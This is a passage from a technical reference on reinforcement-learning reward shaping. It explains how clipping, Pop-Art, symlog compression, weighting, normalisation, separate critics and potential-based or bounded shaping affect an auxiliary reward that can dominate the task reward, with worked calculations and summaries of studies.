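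| Lack of exploration | Near zero, or at a level the added reward explains | Even the best 5% of episodes earn no task reward | Start episodes beside the goal: the agent learns |

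## Scaling, clipping and normalising rewards

Dividing the total reward by a large number does not make the auxiliary reward any less dominant. If the agent receives r + wf and the algorithm divides that sum by s, both rewards shrink by the same factor:

(r + wf) / s = r/s + wf/s

If the algorithm divides only the auxiliary reward wf by s, the agent receives r + wf/s, and the task reward r counts for s times as much relative to the auxiliary reward. Dividing the whole sum by s doesn't change the balance between the two rewards, but it can help the critic by keeping its targets to a manageable size.

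*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves a version of this for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. If the algorithm normalises returns, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant changes nothing. The same is true of adding a constant to all rewards, provided that it raises every return equally. This condition fails when episodes differ in length, so normalising returns does not remove the incentive to avoid the goal.

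### Clipping before and after adding

Clipping replaces any number outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range:

clip(x, −c, c) = max(−c, min(c, x))

The designers of DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings could work for Atari games with very different scores. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that this makes the agent maximise how often it scores instead of how many points it gets. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts as 1, the same as a pellet.

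Clipping the sum of the task reward and a large auxiliary reward erases the task reward. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 10,000,000 at every step and reaching the goal adds 1. An ordinary step then gives 10,000,000 and a successful one 10,000,001. Clipping to between −1 and 1 turns both into 1, so the agent receives the same reward at every step, whatever it does. In a room with a limit of 100 steps and a goal six steps away, walking straight to the goal ends the episode with a return of 6.0, while wandering until time runs out gives 95.2 (calculated for this reference, with a gamma of 0.999). The best policy is therefore to avoid the goal, although clipping the sum does stop the growth loop, because no value can exceed 1,000.

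Clipping the auxiliary reward before adding the task reward keeps successful steps distinguishable from ordinary ones. With a cap of 0.001 and a task reward of 1 for success, an ordinary step gives at most 0.001 and a successful one at least 1. The cap also prevents the auxiliary reward from raising values without limit, since with a discount factor of 0.999 it can add at most 0.001 / (1 − 0.999) = 1 to any value.

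The cap limits the bonus at each step, but the bonuses can still add up over a long episode. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the most a capped bonus can add to the return at a gamma of 0.999. Reaching the goal adds at most 1.

| Cap per step | Over 100 steps | Over 640 steps | Without a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 47 | 100 |
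| 1 | 95 | 473 | 1,000 |

With a per-step cap of 0.01, the bonus in a 640-step maze can add up to almost five times the goal's reward of 1. Only the cap of 0.001 is low enough, at every time limit, that avoiding the goal never yields more reward than reaching it. A designer can also limit the total bonus directly. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains language models to search for information, limits the bonus to 0.25 per answer so that a fully correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

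A tight cap also destroys information. The values that Schraner mapped after reward transfer alone lay between 0.12 and 0.16, so a cap of 0.001 would reduce them all to 0.001, and they would no longer indicate where the goal is. *OpenVLN* (2025), which trains drones to follow instructions given in words, tested its step-by-step reward with caps of 1, 3 and 5 and without a cap. The cap of 5 worked best, while training without a cap was unstable and gave poor results.

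### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as a replacement for clipping. It keeps the critic's training targets at a standard size by doing three things for each new target Y:

1. It updates running averages of the target and its square, μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY and ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY², and computes the spread σ = √(ν − μ²). The step size β sets how fast the averages move.
2. It multiplies the weights of the critic's last layer by σ_old / σ_new and changes the bias b to (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new) / σ_new. This cancels the effect of the new μ and σ, so the critic's predictions stay exactly as they were.
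3. It trains the network on the normalised target, (Y − μ) / σ.

The normalised target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in magnitude, however large the original target is. For a β of 0.0001, this limit is just under 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of the network's gradient in each of 57 Atari games. For 95% of the games, the sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude with the original rewards, almost four with clipped rewards, and less than two with Pop-Art. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 games, and it learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

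In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested the effect of scale alone by multiplying all rewards in Catch, a small game about catching a falling ball, by 1,000. The actor-critic algorithm A2C then scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. When Luo multiplied the rewards by 0.001 instead, both versions scored near zero, so Pop-Art helped only when the rewards were too large.

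In Luo's test there was no second reward to lose. For an agent with an auxiliary reward, a formula from *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what Pop-Art can do. Training on normalised targets is equivalent to replacing each reward r with

(r − (1 − γ)μ) / σ

If a task never ends and every step gives the same bonus b, the average target μ is close to b / (1 − γ). The formula then subtracts almost exactly b from each reward, so the critic can learn the small differences that the task reward makes. But if the bonus varies between states and gives the targets a spread of 10,000, the formula scales a task reward of 1 down to 0.0001.

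Pop-Art does not remove the incentive to avoid the goal. The end of an episode still has a true value of zero, which becomes −μ/σ on the normalised scale, so finishing is as unattractive as before. It also does not stop the growth loop, because the next task reuses the unnormalised value prediction.

Single-precision arithmetic also causes a problem at the size Schraner observed. The square of ten million is 10¹⁴, where single-precision numbers are about 8.4 million apart, so subtracting μ² from ν can erase any spread below about 2,900 (calculated for this reference). Implementations usually limit σ as well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) kept it between 0.001 and 1,000, and *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) kept it between 0.0001 and a million.

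### Compressing the critic's targets

A logarithm can also bring very large targets down to a size that a network can handle. DreamerV3 uses

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which barely changes numbers near zero and turns ten million into 16.1. The critic learns to predict symlog of the return, and the algorithm converts its output back with the inverse function, symexp(x) = sign(x) × (exp(|x|) − 1).

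Compression can greatly reduce the competition between critic and policy in a shared network. With Schraner's settings, if the critic carries a uniform value c into the next task, its first target there is about 20.6c. After compression, the critic's error is ln 20.6, or about 3, for any large c. Gradient clipping then reduces the policy's gradient from 1 to 0.16, under the assumptions in the section on why the learning algorithm loses the smaller reward. Without compression, clipping would leave almost none of that gradient if c were ten million.

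The critic pays for this with precision. Near ten million, an extra reward of 1 moves the compressed target by only 0.0000001. An error of 0.1% in the compressed prediction becomes an error of about 160,000 after conversion, compared with 10,000 for an uncompressed critic with the same percentage error. The logarithm also distorts averages. If half of all attempts return 1 and the rest return 0, the correct value is 0.5, but a critic trained on compressed targets with squared error learns 0.41. (These figures, and those for the gradient, were calculated for this reference.)

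The measured effect of symlog depends on whether the rewards needed compressing. Sullivan and colleagues found that PPO performed worse on Atari without reward clipping. Adding all the DreamerV3 techniques recovered most of the lost performance, but PPO with clipped rewards still did slightly better. On 35 simulated control tasks whose rewards were already a suitable size, adding symlog made PPO perform worse. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) reports that a critic trained with symlog worked reliably with dense and sparse rewards of different sizes.

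Luo examined Disco103, a learning rule discovered by computer search. The rule compresses values with a formula based on the square root. On Catch, it scored at least 0.8 whether the rewards were a thousand times smaller or a thousand times larger than normal. This robustness depends partly on a memory that the rule carries from one update to the next. When Luo reset this memory after every update, Disco103 still coped with the larger rewards but not with the smaller ones.

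None of these methods stops the growth loop if the next task reuses the value after conversion. A designer could reuse the compressed value instead. By this reference's calculation, growth would then stop at a value of about 9,100, assuming complete fitting, endless episodes and a gamma of 0.999. But the student would still receive about 9.1 per step, which is hundreds of times the smallest bonus that makes avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it in a small room.

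### A fixed weight

Multiplying the auxiliary reward by a small weight w is the simplest way to change its balance with the task reward. Scaling preserves the relative differences between states, which clipping can erase. For a reused value function, a weight below 1 − γ also stops the growth loop, as calculated earlier.

Weights do not carry over well from one method to another. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) lists published weights for exploration bonuses that range from 0.000003 to 100. The bonuses at both extremes had not been normalised, so much of this range may reflect differences in the size of the bonuses themselves.

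Malegaonkar and colleagues normalised their bonuses by a running standard deviation, but the results still depended strongly on the bonus weight. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid within 128 steps, and a wrong step sent them back to the start. After 5 million training steps, agents with either of two kinds of memory network succeeded in about 22% of episodes at a weight of 0.03, but in none at 0.1. Each result at 0.1 comes from a single run, but the ten runs at 0.03 varied so little that chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

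At a weight of 0.03, the bonus averaged 0.021 per step. A constant bonus above 0.012 per step would make it worthwhile to avoid a goal 20 steps away (threshold calculated for this reference). The agents may have learned the task anyway because this bonus rewards novelty within each episode, so standing still should earn less than the average.

A second bonus with the same weight added only 0.002 per step, because the agent received it only when it first reached something new in an episode. Both bonuses helped when the task rewarded only success. When the task also rewarded each step along the path, the larger bonus lowered the average success rate from 49% to 39%, while the smaller one raised it to 51%. In another version, each wrong step carried a penalty of 1/128, and agents without a bonus never reached the goal. With the smaller bonus they began to learn, although it averaged only 0.3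 times the penalty.

An auxiliary reward may not help even when its weight is chosen by search. In *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the tuned exploration bonus modestly improved DreamerV3 in Crafter, a survival game, but lowered its returns in MiniGrid and made them more variable. In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), an agent built on a vision-language model did best with a curiosity weight between 0.1 and 0.3, and a weight of 0.5 distracted it from the task.

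A fixed weight removes the incentive to avoid the goal only while the weighted bonus stays below the threshold, and it stops the bonus from obscuring the task reward only while the bonus stays small. If the bonus grows, the designer has to change the weight, which a later section covers.

### Dividing by a running standard deviation

An algorithm can also adjust to the size of a bonus by dividing it by its recent spread:

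normalised bonus = f / σ

In random network distillation, the bonus is a prediction error, which varies greatly between games and shrinks during training. Burda and colleagues therefore divided the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns (the discounted sums of the bonuses). They clipped the task reward to between −1 and 1 but did not clip the normalised bonus, and they gave the task reward a weight of 2 and the bonus a weight of 1.

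Dividing by the spread does not guarantee a small bonus. Take a constant bonus in a room where every episode lasts 100 steps, and suppose that the algorithm adds up the bonuses from zero in each episode. At a gamma of 0.999, the running sum has a standard deviation of about 27.5 times the bonus. After division, a bonus of any size, even ten million, becomes 0.036 per step. This stops the growth loop, but 0.036 is still about three times the threshold for avoiding a goal six steps away, so the designer needs an additional weight below 0.3. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

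If the running sum never restarts, the growth loop can continue even when the bonus is divided by the sum's spread. In the earlier example with two squares, complete fitting multiplied the average value by 1,000 per task but the gap between the squares by only 10. Once the running sum has settled, its spread depends on that gap, not on the average, so the average bonus after division still grows a hundredfold per task.

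Subtracting the mean closes this loophole. *Adventurer* (2025) normalises its exploration bonus as

(f − average f + average r) / σ_f

where the averages and the standard deviation σ_f are running estimates. A constant offset in the bonus cancels, along with the incentive it gives to avoid the goal. States with an above-average bonus remain attractive, however, and the division brings any remaining variation to a standard deviation of 1, even if it is only noise. The bonus still needs a weight for this reason.

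*K-Score* (2026) notes that the running estimates used for normalisation also lag when the size of the reward changes. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trained language models with an unbounded auxiliary reward. Normalising that reward by running averages still allowed updates large enough to dominate the task reward.

Many algorithms apply the same division to the total reward. This cannot change the balance between the task and auxiliary rewards, but it can make learning more stable. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides rewards by the running spread of the discounted return and limits the size of the result. On a task that rewards the agent only for swinging up and balancing a pole, the average score was 848 with this scaling and 715 without it, though the scores without it varied widely. Removing the limit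 lowered the score on a simpler balancing task from 999 to 694.

Normalising rewards can also do harm. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) rewarded agents for gaining influence over their own future. Normalising rewards throughout training significantly reduced the influence the agents learned to achieve in Craftax-Classic, a survival game, but made little difference in tasks with continuous movement.

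### Separate critics

A critic for each reward lets the designer adjust the two before they meet in the policy update. Burda and colleagues computed an advantage from each of their two value estimates, described earlier, and added them:

A = w_task × A_task + w_aux × A_aux

The main benefit was that each reward could have its own discount factor. Raising the task reward's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score in Montezuma's Revenge, but raising the bonus's discount factor as well made the score worse. A lower discount factor also limits the damage a bonus can do, because it reduces the bonus's maximum discounted return.

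Burda and colleagues found that a single value estimate did slightly better than separate estimates for each reward when both rewards stopped at the end of each game and had the same gamma. Separate estimates are also unlikely to help when the auxiliary reward is far too large, because adding the two advantages without rescaling them leaves that reward just as dominant.

Normalising each advantage before adding them changes the balance:

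A = A_task / σ_task + β × A_aux / σ_aux

If the two advantages are uncorrelated, the task's advantage has a correlation of 1 / √(1 + β²) with the total, whatever the size of the auxiliary reward. This is 0.71 when β is 1 and 0.995 when β is 0.1, compared with 0.025 or less in the earlier corridor example.

Normalising the two advantages separately can also remove the incentive to avoid the goal. Suppose both rewards depend only on whether the agent finishes. Finishing brings the task reward and ends the bonus, so the two normalised advantages are equal in size and opposite in sign. Their weighted sum then favours finishing whenever β is below 1, however large the bonus is. This works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. Before the first success, A_task contains only the critic's errors, so σ_task needs a lower limit to keep normalisation from amplifying them.

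Separate critics can also break the growth loop directly. If the next task reuses only the task critic's estimates, earlier auxiliary rewards don't enter the new auxiliary reward and so can't accumulate. In Schraner's mazes, the correct task values cannot exceed 1. But the two critics should not share a network, because a large bonus can still interfere with the task estimates through shared layers, as the coin experiment in *Agent57* showed.

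### Which failure each method repairs

The entries assume a reused value function or another auxiliary reward that is far larger than the task reward.

| Method | Stops the growth loop | Removes the incentive to avoid the goal | Restores the lost signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping the sum | Yes | No, can create it | No, erases the task reward |
| Clipping the auxiliary reward | Yes | With a cap below the threshold | Yes, if the cap is low |
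| Pop-Art on the total | No | No | Only if the bonus is nearly uniform |
| Symlog on the critic's targets | No | No | Partly: protects the policy's gradient but makes the critic less precise |
| Fixed weight | Below 1 − γ | While the weighted bonus is below the threshold | While the weighted bonus stays small |
| Dividing the bonus by its spread | If the running sum restarts with each episode | Only with an additional weight | Yes, if the normalised bonus is small |
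| Subtracting the mean, then dividing | Yes | For the uniform part of the bonus | With a small weight |
| Separate critics with normalised advantages | If only task values are reused | If β is below 1 and the agent sometimes succeeds | After the first successes |

Based on the table, a reasonable choice for Schraner's mazes would be to reuse only the task critic's values, with a weight of 0.001. The added reward would then never exceed 0.001 per step, which is below the threshold at which the student starts avoiding the goal. Schraner did not test this, and a value-based reward small enough to be safe at every step would probably give the student little guidance. At a gamma of 0.999, the correct values one step and ten steps from the goal differ by only 0.009, so after weighting, the student would receive only 0.000009 more per step at the nearer position (calculated for this reference).

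## Potential-based and bounded shaping

Potential-based shaping can reuse a value function at full weight without making it worthwhile to avoid the goal, because it rewards changes in value instead of the value itself. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. An agent that climbs to a higher potential and then goes back loses what it gained, so it can't profit from going round in circles.

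### Why the added rewards cancel

Forbes and colleagues write out the proof for tasks with episodes. Suppose that the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N, where the episode ends. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁))

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For example, γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second. Only two terms remain:

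γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final potential is zero, the added return is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Likewise, from any later state s, each action-value Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, and so does the discounted final potential γᴺΦ(s_N), as long as the potentials are bounded.

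The corridor from the first section shows how potential-based shaping differs from adding raw values. The table, calculated for this reference, uses the correct values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells A, B and C, and sets the potential to zero at both ends.

| Step | Total reward with raw values added | Total reward with values as potentials |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.81 | 0 |
| B to C | 0.90 | 0 |
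| C to the goal | 2.00 | 0 |
| C back to B | 1.00 | −0.19 |
| B back to A | 0.90 | −0.171 |
| A to the dead end | 0.81 | −0.81 |

The rewards in the last column equal the advantages under the best policy. Every right step gives zero and every wrong step gives a negative reward, so the agent can recognise a mistake without waiting for the goal's value to spread back. With raw values, moving between B and C forever has a return of 9.3 from A, compared with 3.24 for walking to the goal. With potentials, the loop has a return of −0.81 and the walk 0.

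### When the guarantee holds

F must use the same discount factor as the agent's returns, or the terms don't cancel. The potential at the end of an episode must also be zero. Forbes and colleagues credit this condition to Grześ (2017), who extended the original proof to episodes that can end in different states. Suppose the corridor's dead end had a potential of 1 and the goal a potential of zero. From A, stepping into the dead end would return 0.9 − Φ(A) and walking to the goal would return 0.81 − Φ(A), so the best policy would be to step into the dead end (calculated for this reference).

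Time limits also count as endings. As Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no later step subtracts what the last step added.

Ng, Harada and Russell's original proof used potentials that depend only on the state. Later work allowed them to change with time as well. If the potential also depends on the action, Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). This can change how the actions rank, so the agent has to add the potential back before it chooses. Forbes and colleagues report that a 2015 method for converting any reward into this form preserves the best choice only for the first action of an episode.

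### Old values as potentials

Schraner's thesis builds on work by Narvekar and Stone that reused old values in this form. Narvekar (2018), in *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that learned the game Ms. Pac-Man through a sequence of easier mazes. The potential on each new maze was the sum of the action-values from all earlier ones:

Φ(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

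This sum need not grow with every task. If the agent learns each task with the current sum as its potential, its new estimate is the task's ordinary value minus that sum. Adding the new estimate to the sum therefore leaves only the ordinary value of the latest task. This result was calculated for this reference, assuming complete fitting and a discount factor of 0.999, the same as in Schraner's experiment. In that experiment, complete fitting to raw values would multiply them by 1,000 per task.

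The agent could choose from 14 easier mazes before it faced the full one, which had four ghosts. Over 500 runs, agents with a learned curriculum reached 2,000 points in fewer game steps than agents trained only on the full maze, whether they transferred knowledge as potentials or by copying the value function's weights. However, the value function was a weighted sum of hand-designed features, so the result doesn't show how a neural network would perform. The paper's printed formula for the difference of potentials also omits the factor γ. Strictly, this breaks the cancellation, but with γ = 0.999 the two versions differ by only a thousandth of the potential per step.

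In Schraner's smallest room, a uniform value of 0.14 used as a potential would add −0.00014 per ordinary step and −0.14 at the end. The discounted total is −0.14 for every episode, so the student would have no reason to avoid the goal. As a raw reward, the same value gave 13.3 to a student that wandered until time ran out. If the old values were correct, a step towards the goal would give zero, standing still about −0.001, and a step away about −0.002. These hints are small, but the student wouldn't have to outweigh a bonus for wandering to follow them. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

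### A potential of ten million

The guarantee concerns which policy is best and puts no limit on the size of the added rewards. Take a potential of 10 million in every state, a gamma of 0.999, and a potential of zero at the end. Every ordinary step then adds

0.999 × 10,000,000 − 10,000,000 = −10,000

and the last step adds −10 million. The discounted total is −10 million for every episode, long or short. The best policy is therefore still to walk to the goal, but the critic errors, rounding and gradient clipping described earlier would hide the task reward here as well.

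A mistake at the end of the episode would also be costly. If the designer forgot to set the final potential to zero, the last step would add only −10,000, like the others. An episode of six steps would then lose about 60,000 and one of 100 steps about 950,000. In a maze that ends only at the goal, this would push the agent towards the goal. In an environment where the agent can also fail, it would make the quickest failure attractive. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

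Even with a correct ending, the first lessons are misleading. Müller and Kudenko look at an agent whose action-values all start at the same number, Q_init. When Q-learning first tries an action, it raises that action's value only if the total reward for the step exceeds

(1 − γ) × Q_init

Suppose Q_init is zero and the potential is 10 million. A first success then has a total reward of −9,999,999, while an ordinary step has −10,000. After one try of each, reaching the goal looks about a thousand times worse than wandering. The agent ranks the two correctly only once it has learned that wandering also has a long-run return of −10 million.

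Müller and Kudenko derive limits on the potential that prevent such false signals. If an ordinary step has a task reward of r_step and reaching the goal has r_goal, then every non-final state should satisfy

r_step − (1 − γ)Q_init < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q_init

The potential should stay between two limits. If it is above the upper limit, reaching the goal at first looks bad to the agent, and if it is below the lower limit, ending the episode anywhere else looks good. With initial values of zero, no reward for ordinary steps and a goal reward of 1, the limits are 0 and 1.

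### Initial values can decide whether shaping helps

A potential within these limits can still fail to help. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the best possible potential, which was the correct value of every square in a 25-by-25 grid. Whether all action-values started at 1 or all at −1, the agent hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps.

This is because, as in the corridor, right steps give a total reward of zero and wrong ones give less. If the agent's initial values are 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. If they are −1, even many wrong steps turn out better than estimated, and the agent repeats whichever it happened to try first. Starting at zero worked much better, although the agent still couldn't tell untried actions from right ones. It learned fastest with initial values just below zero, where right steps turn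 out better than estimated and wrong ones worse.

This sensitivity follows from a 2003 result by Wiewiora. For an agent that keeps its values in a table, shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial values and learning without shaping. Transferring the old weights and also using the old values as potentials would therefore be equivalent to starting from twice the old values.

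Initial values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They add b / (γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state, which raises the reward of every step by b except the last. They choose

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r_step

so that an ordinary step without any change in potential looks neither good nor bad. In a grid world with a reward only at the goal, they tried initial values of −1, 0 and 1, and in each case only the matching shift led to the best route within 250,000 steps.

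The shift has a side effect because the potential must still be zero at the end of the episode. With a reward of −1 per step, initial values of zero and a gamma of 0.95, b is 1 and the potential of every non-final state falls by 20, so any ending, including running out of time, receives an extra 20 (calculated for this reference). In the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, some agents learned quickly, while others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. The potential's guarantee still held for these agents, but they would have needed far more training to benefit from it.

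The shift also helped neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the reward is -1 per step. Only agents with b = 0 or b = 1 solved the task reliably, and those with b = 1 did best. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole for a reward of 1 per step, shaping helped when b was zero or negative, while any positive b kept performance near zero. Each setting had ten runs.

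When the potential is high, discounting can also make the added reward negative for a step that makes progress. A step that raises the potential by δ earns a positive added reward only if δ is greater than (1 − γ)Φ(s) / γ. With a gamma of 0.999, δ must exceed about 0.001 at a potential of 1, and about 10,010 at a potential of 10 million (calculated for this reference).

### The agent's current estimate as the potential

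In bootstrapped reward shaping, the method introduced earlier that uses Φ(s) = ηV(s), the potential changes whenever the agent updates its estimate. The telescoping proof covers a potential that stays fixed during training, so Adamczyk and colleagues needed a separate proof of convergence. They take any two value estimates and ask how far apart these can be after a complete update. The potential deducted for the current state contributes at most |η| times the old distance. The next state's value now counts 1 + η times, so it contributes at most γ|1 + η| times the old distance. The estimates must therefore converge if

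|η| + γ|1 + η| < 1

Solving this for η gives the range stated earlier, with an upper limit of about 0.005 when gamma is 0.99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it doesn't rule out the weight of about 2 that worked best on Atari.

The limit protects against the worst pattern of errors. This pattern can occur when two states lead only to each other, with one estimate too high by 1 and the other too low by 1. A complete update reverses the sign of each error and changes its size to η + γ(1 + η), so the errors grow when η exceeds the limit.

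A uniform error behaves very differently. If every estimate is too high by c, a complete update leaves an error of

γc − η(1 − γ)c

At a gamma of 0.99 and an η of 2, this is 0.97c, so the inflation dies out faster than it would without shaping, where 0.99c remains. A raw reward doesn't have the deduction in this formula, so the inflation would grow. (The calculations for the two error patterns were made for this reference.)

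Small learning rates also make large weights safer. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for temporal-difference learning of state values, their method makes the same updates as ordinary learning with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and the rewards divided by 1 + η. Their convergence proof assumes complete updates, which correspond to a learning rate of 1. An η of 2 would raise the effective rate to 3, so each correction would overshoot its target. With the same η and a learning rate of 0.1, the effective rate is only 0.3. For a table of state values, learning is guaranteed to converge if the learning rate times 1 + η is at most 1 (derived for this reference). The Atari agents had a learning rate of 0.0001, which may explain why they tolerated such a large weight, although a neural network's learning rate isn't directly comparable to a table's.

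The method may help because it shrinks the values without shrinking the differences between actions. The formula for the action-values implies that the advantages keep their ordinary size. In the earlier Seaquest example, an η of 2 would lower the average value from 15 to 5 and leave the 0.04 gap between the two best actions unchanged (calculated for this reference).

In the Atari experiments, Adamczyk and colleagues tried six non-zero weights with five random seeds each, then compared each game's best weight against no shaping, which favours the method. They also clipped the task rewards to −1, 0 or 1, so the experiments don't show whether the method could recover from an estimate already in the millions.

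### Repaying a bonus at the end of the episode

An exploration bonus doesn't normally have the form of a potential difference. Forbes and colleagues convert it by paying the bonus as usual and taking all of it back on the last step. A bonus f received k steps before the end requires a repayment of f / γᵏ, because discounting makes the later repayment count for less. The last step of an episode with N steps therefore adds

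−U₀ / γᴺ⁻¹

where U₀ is the discounted sum of all earlier bonuses. This preserves the best policies if no bonus depends on the agent's later actions, which excludes most rewards for gaining influence over the future.

The delay is deliberately long because an agent that quickly learned that the bonus always cancels would stop following the hint. In small grid worlds, the method kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes made learning faster. But the later deduction that cancels the bonus grows exponentially with the delay. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the deduction for a single bonus of 1.

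| Steps until repayment | Gamma 0.99 | Gamma 0.995 | Gamma 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.001 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 640 | 620 | 25 | 1.9 |
| 4,500 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 billion | 90 |

The earlier successes came from episodes of at most 640 steps. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, then tried the method in Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode could last 4,500 steps. They trained the agent with PPO, a random network distillation bonus and a gamma of 0.99. Dividing by 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰ multiplies the repayment by about 10¹⁹, and they observed final rewards of that magnitude.

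The agent's action probabilities saturated almost immediately. It chose to stand still with a probability of nearly 1, stopped exploring, and never obtained any task reward. A version that first subtracts the average bonus, which should center the repayments on zero, failed in the same way. Each version had only one run, but the rewards matched the size the formula predicts, so the failures are unlikely to be due to chance. The guarantee didn't help because it applies to an agent that has finished learning, and PPO's clip on policy changes didn't prevent the saturation either.

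Repaying each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps avoids the explosion. In single runs with different delays, shorter ones were consistently better, and a delay of one step was best. The reward added at each step is then

fₜ − fₜ₋₁ / γ

where fₜ is the current bonus and fₜ₋₁ the previous one. Almost nothing remains of a steady bonus, so only a sudden rise in novelty gives the agent a noticeable hint. Over ten runs each, two versions with this delay scored significantly lower than agents that kept the whole bonus. The study also tested methods that change the weight of the bonus during training, which the next section covers.

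### Limiting the bonus below the value of success

A designer can also let the agent keep some bonuses, provided that failure never earns more than success. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does this for agents that follow written instructions in a grid world, such as putting a red ball next to a green key. The agent receives a bonus λ for completing a simpler instruction that helps with the task, such as going to the red ball. It can earn each bonus only once per episode.

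If the agent succeeds, the last step takes back all its bonuses, so the episode returns exactly the task reward. If it fails, it keeps them, because a repayment would erase the hint from the very episodes in which the agent needs it. Failure stays less attractive than success if

λ < γᴴ × r_H / K

where H is the step limit, r_H the task reward for succeeding at the last moment, and K the number of simpler instructions. A failed episode can collect at most K bonuses, and the formula keeps their sum below the return of the slowest success.

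One of the tasks had a limit of 128 steps and 36 simpler instructions. With a gamma of 0.99 and a reward of 2 for the slowest success, λ has to stay below 0.015. Knowledge of the task can relax this limit. If the designer knows that the best policy always succeeds within 20 steps, the limit rises to 0.39. Repayment is also harmless at this episode length, since 128 steps multiply a bonus by at most 3.6. A reused value arrives at every step, so K would be the number of steps. In Schraner's smallest room, the rule then gives a limit of 0.0009 per step, close to the cap of 0.001 found earlier. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

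The bonus sped up learning in several of the six tasks, with three runs per method. It made no difference where the simpler instructions were about as hard as the task itself, and helped only slightly in a task with more than a million possible instructions.

Even a safely bounded auxiliary reward can harm learning if it is inaccurate. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise when the agent had completed a simpler instruction. Cutting the classifier's training data from 15,000 examples to 2,000 didn't hurt the agent's learning, but the agent learned less well with 500. With 100 examples, the classifier was right only 66% of the time, and the noisy bonuses kept the agent from learning properly.

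### Approximate values as a guide and a ceiling

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, use approximate values, written Ṽ, in two ways that limit their influence. The first is an exploration bonus roughly proportional to

Ṽ(s) / √N(s, a)

where N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s. The agent explores promising states first, but the bonus fades with every visit. The second is a ceiling: no value estimate may exceed βṼ(s), where β is a factor large enough that βṼ(s) is never below the correct value.

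The ceiling lets the agent rule out parts of the environment. If the highest permitted value of an action is lower than what the agent can get from another action, the agent soon stops trying it and never explores the states that only this action leads to. Gupta and colleagues proved that the difficulty of learning then depends mainly on the states that remain. In their simulations, the gain was large in a maze that started between two corridors, only one of which led to the goal, and much smaller in a maze with a single corridor.

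They also compared the fading bonus with the common practice of adding Ṽ directly to the reward. When the approximate values were misleading, the agent with Ṽ added to its reward got stuck before the goal, while the agent with the fading bonus reached it.

Another test added random noise with variance 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the approximate values. More noise worsened the results, but the agent still did better than one without approximate values. All these experiments used small mazes, with tables instead of neural networks and three random seeds each.

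Random noise raises some values and lowers others, whereas a growth loop inflates all of them. If Ṽ were 10 million everywhere, the ceiling would rule out nothing. The simulations multiplied the bonus by 0.1, so it would start at a million, and the agent would have to take each action 10 quadrillion times before the bonus fell to 0.01 (calculated for this reference). If the values are much too low, the ceiling can fall below the correct value and lead the agent to abandon the right path. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested an algorithm that chooses β from several candidates during training. It did about as well as an agent given the right β, except when the approximate values were far off.

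## Weights that change during training

A fixed weight has to work for the whole run, but the agent needs an auxiliary reward most before it has found the task reward. Several methods therefore change the weight during training, either on a preset schedule or in response to a measure of task performance.

### Linear decay to zero

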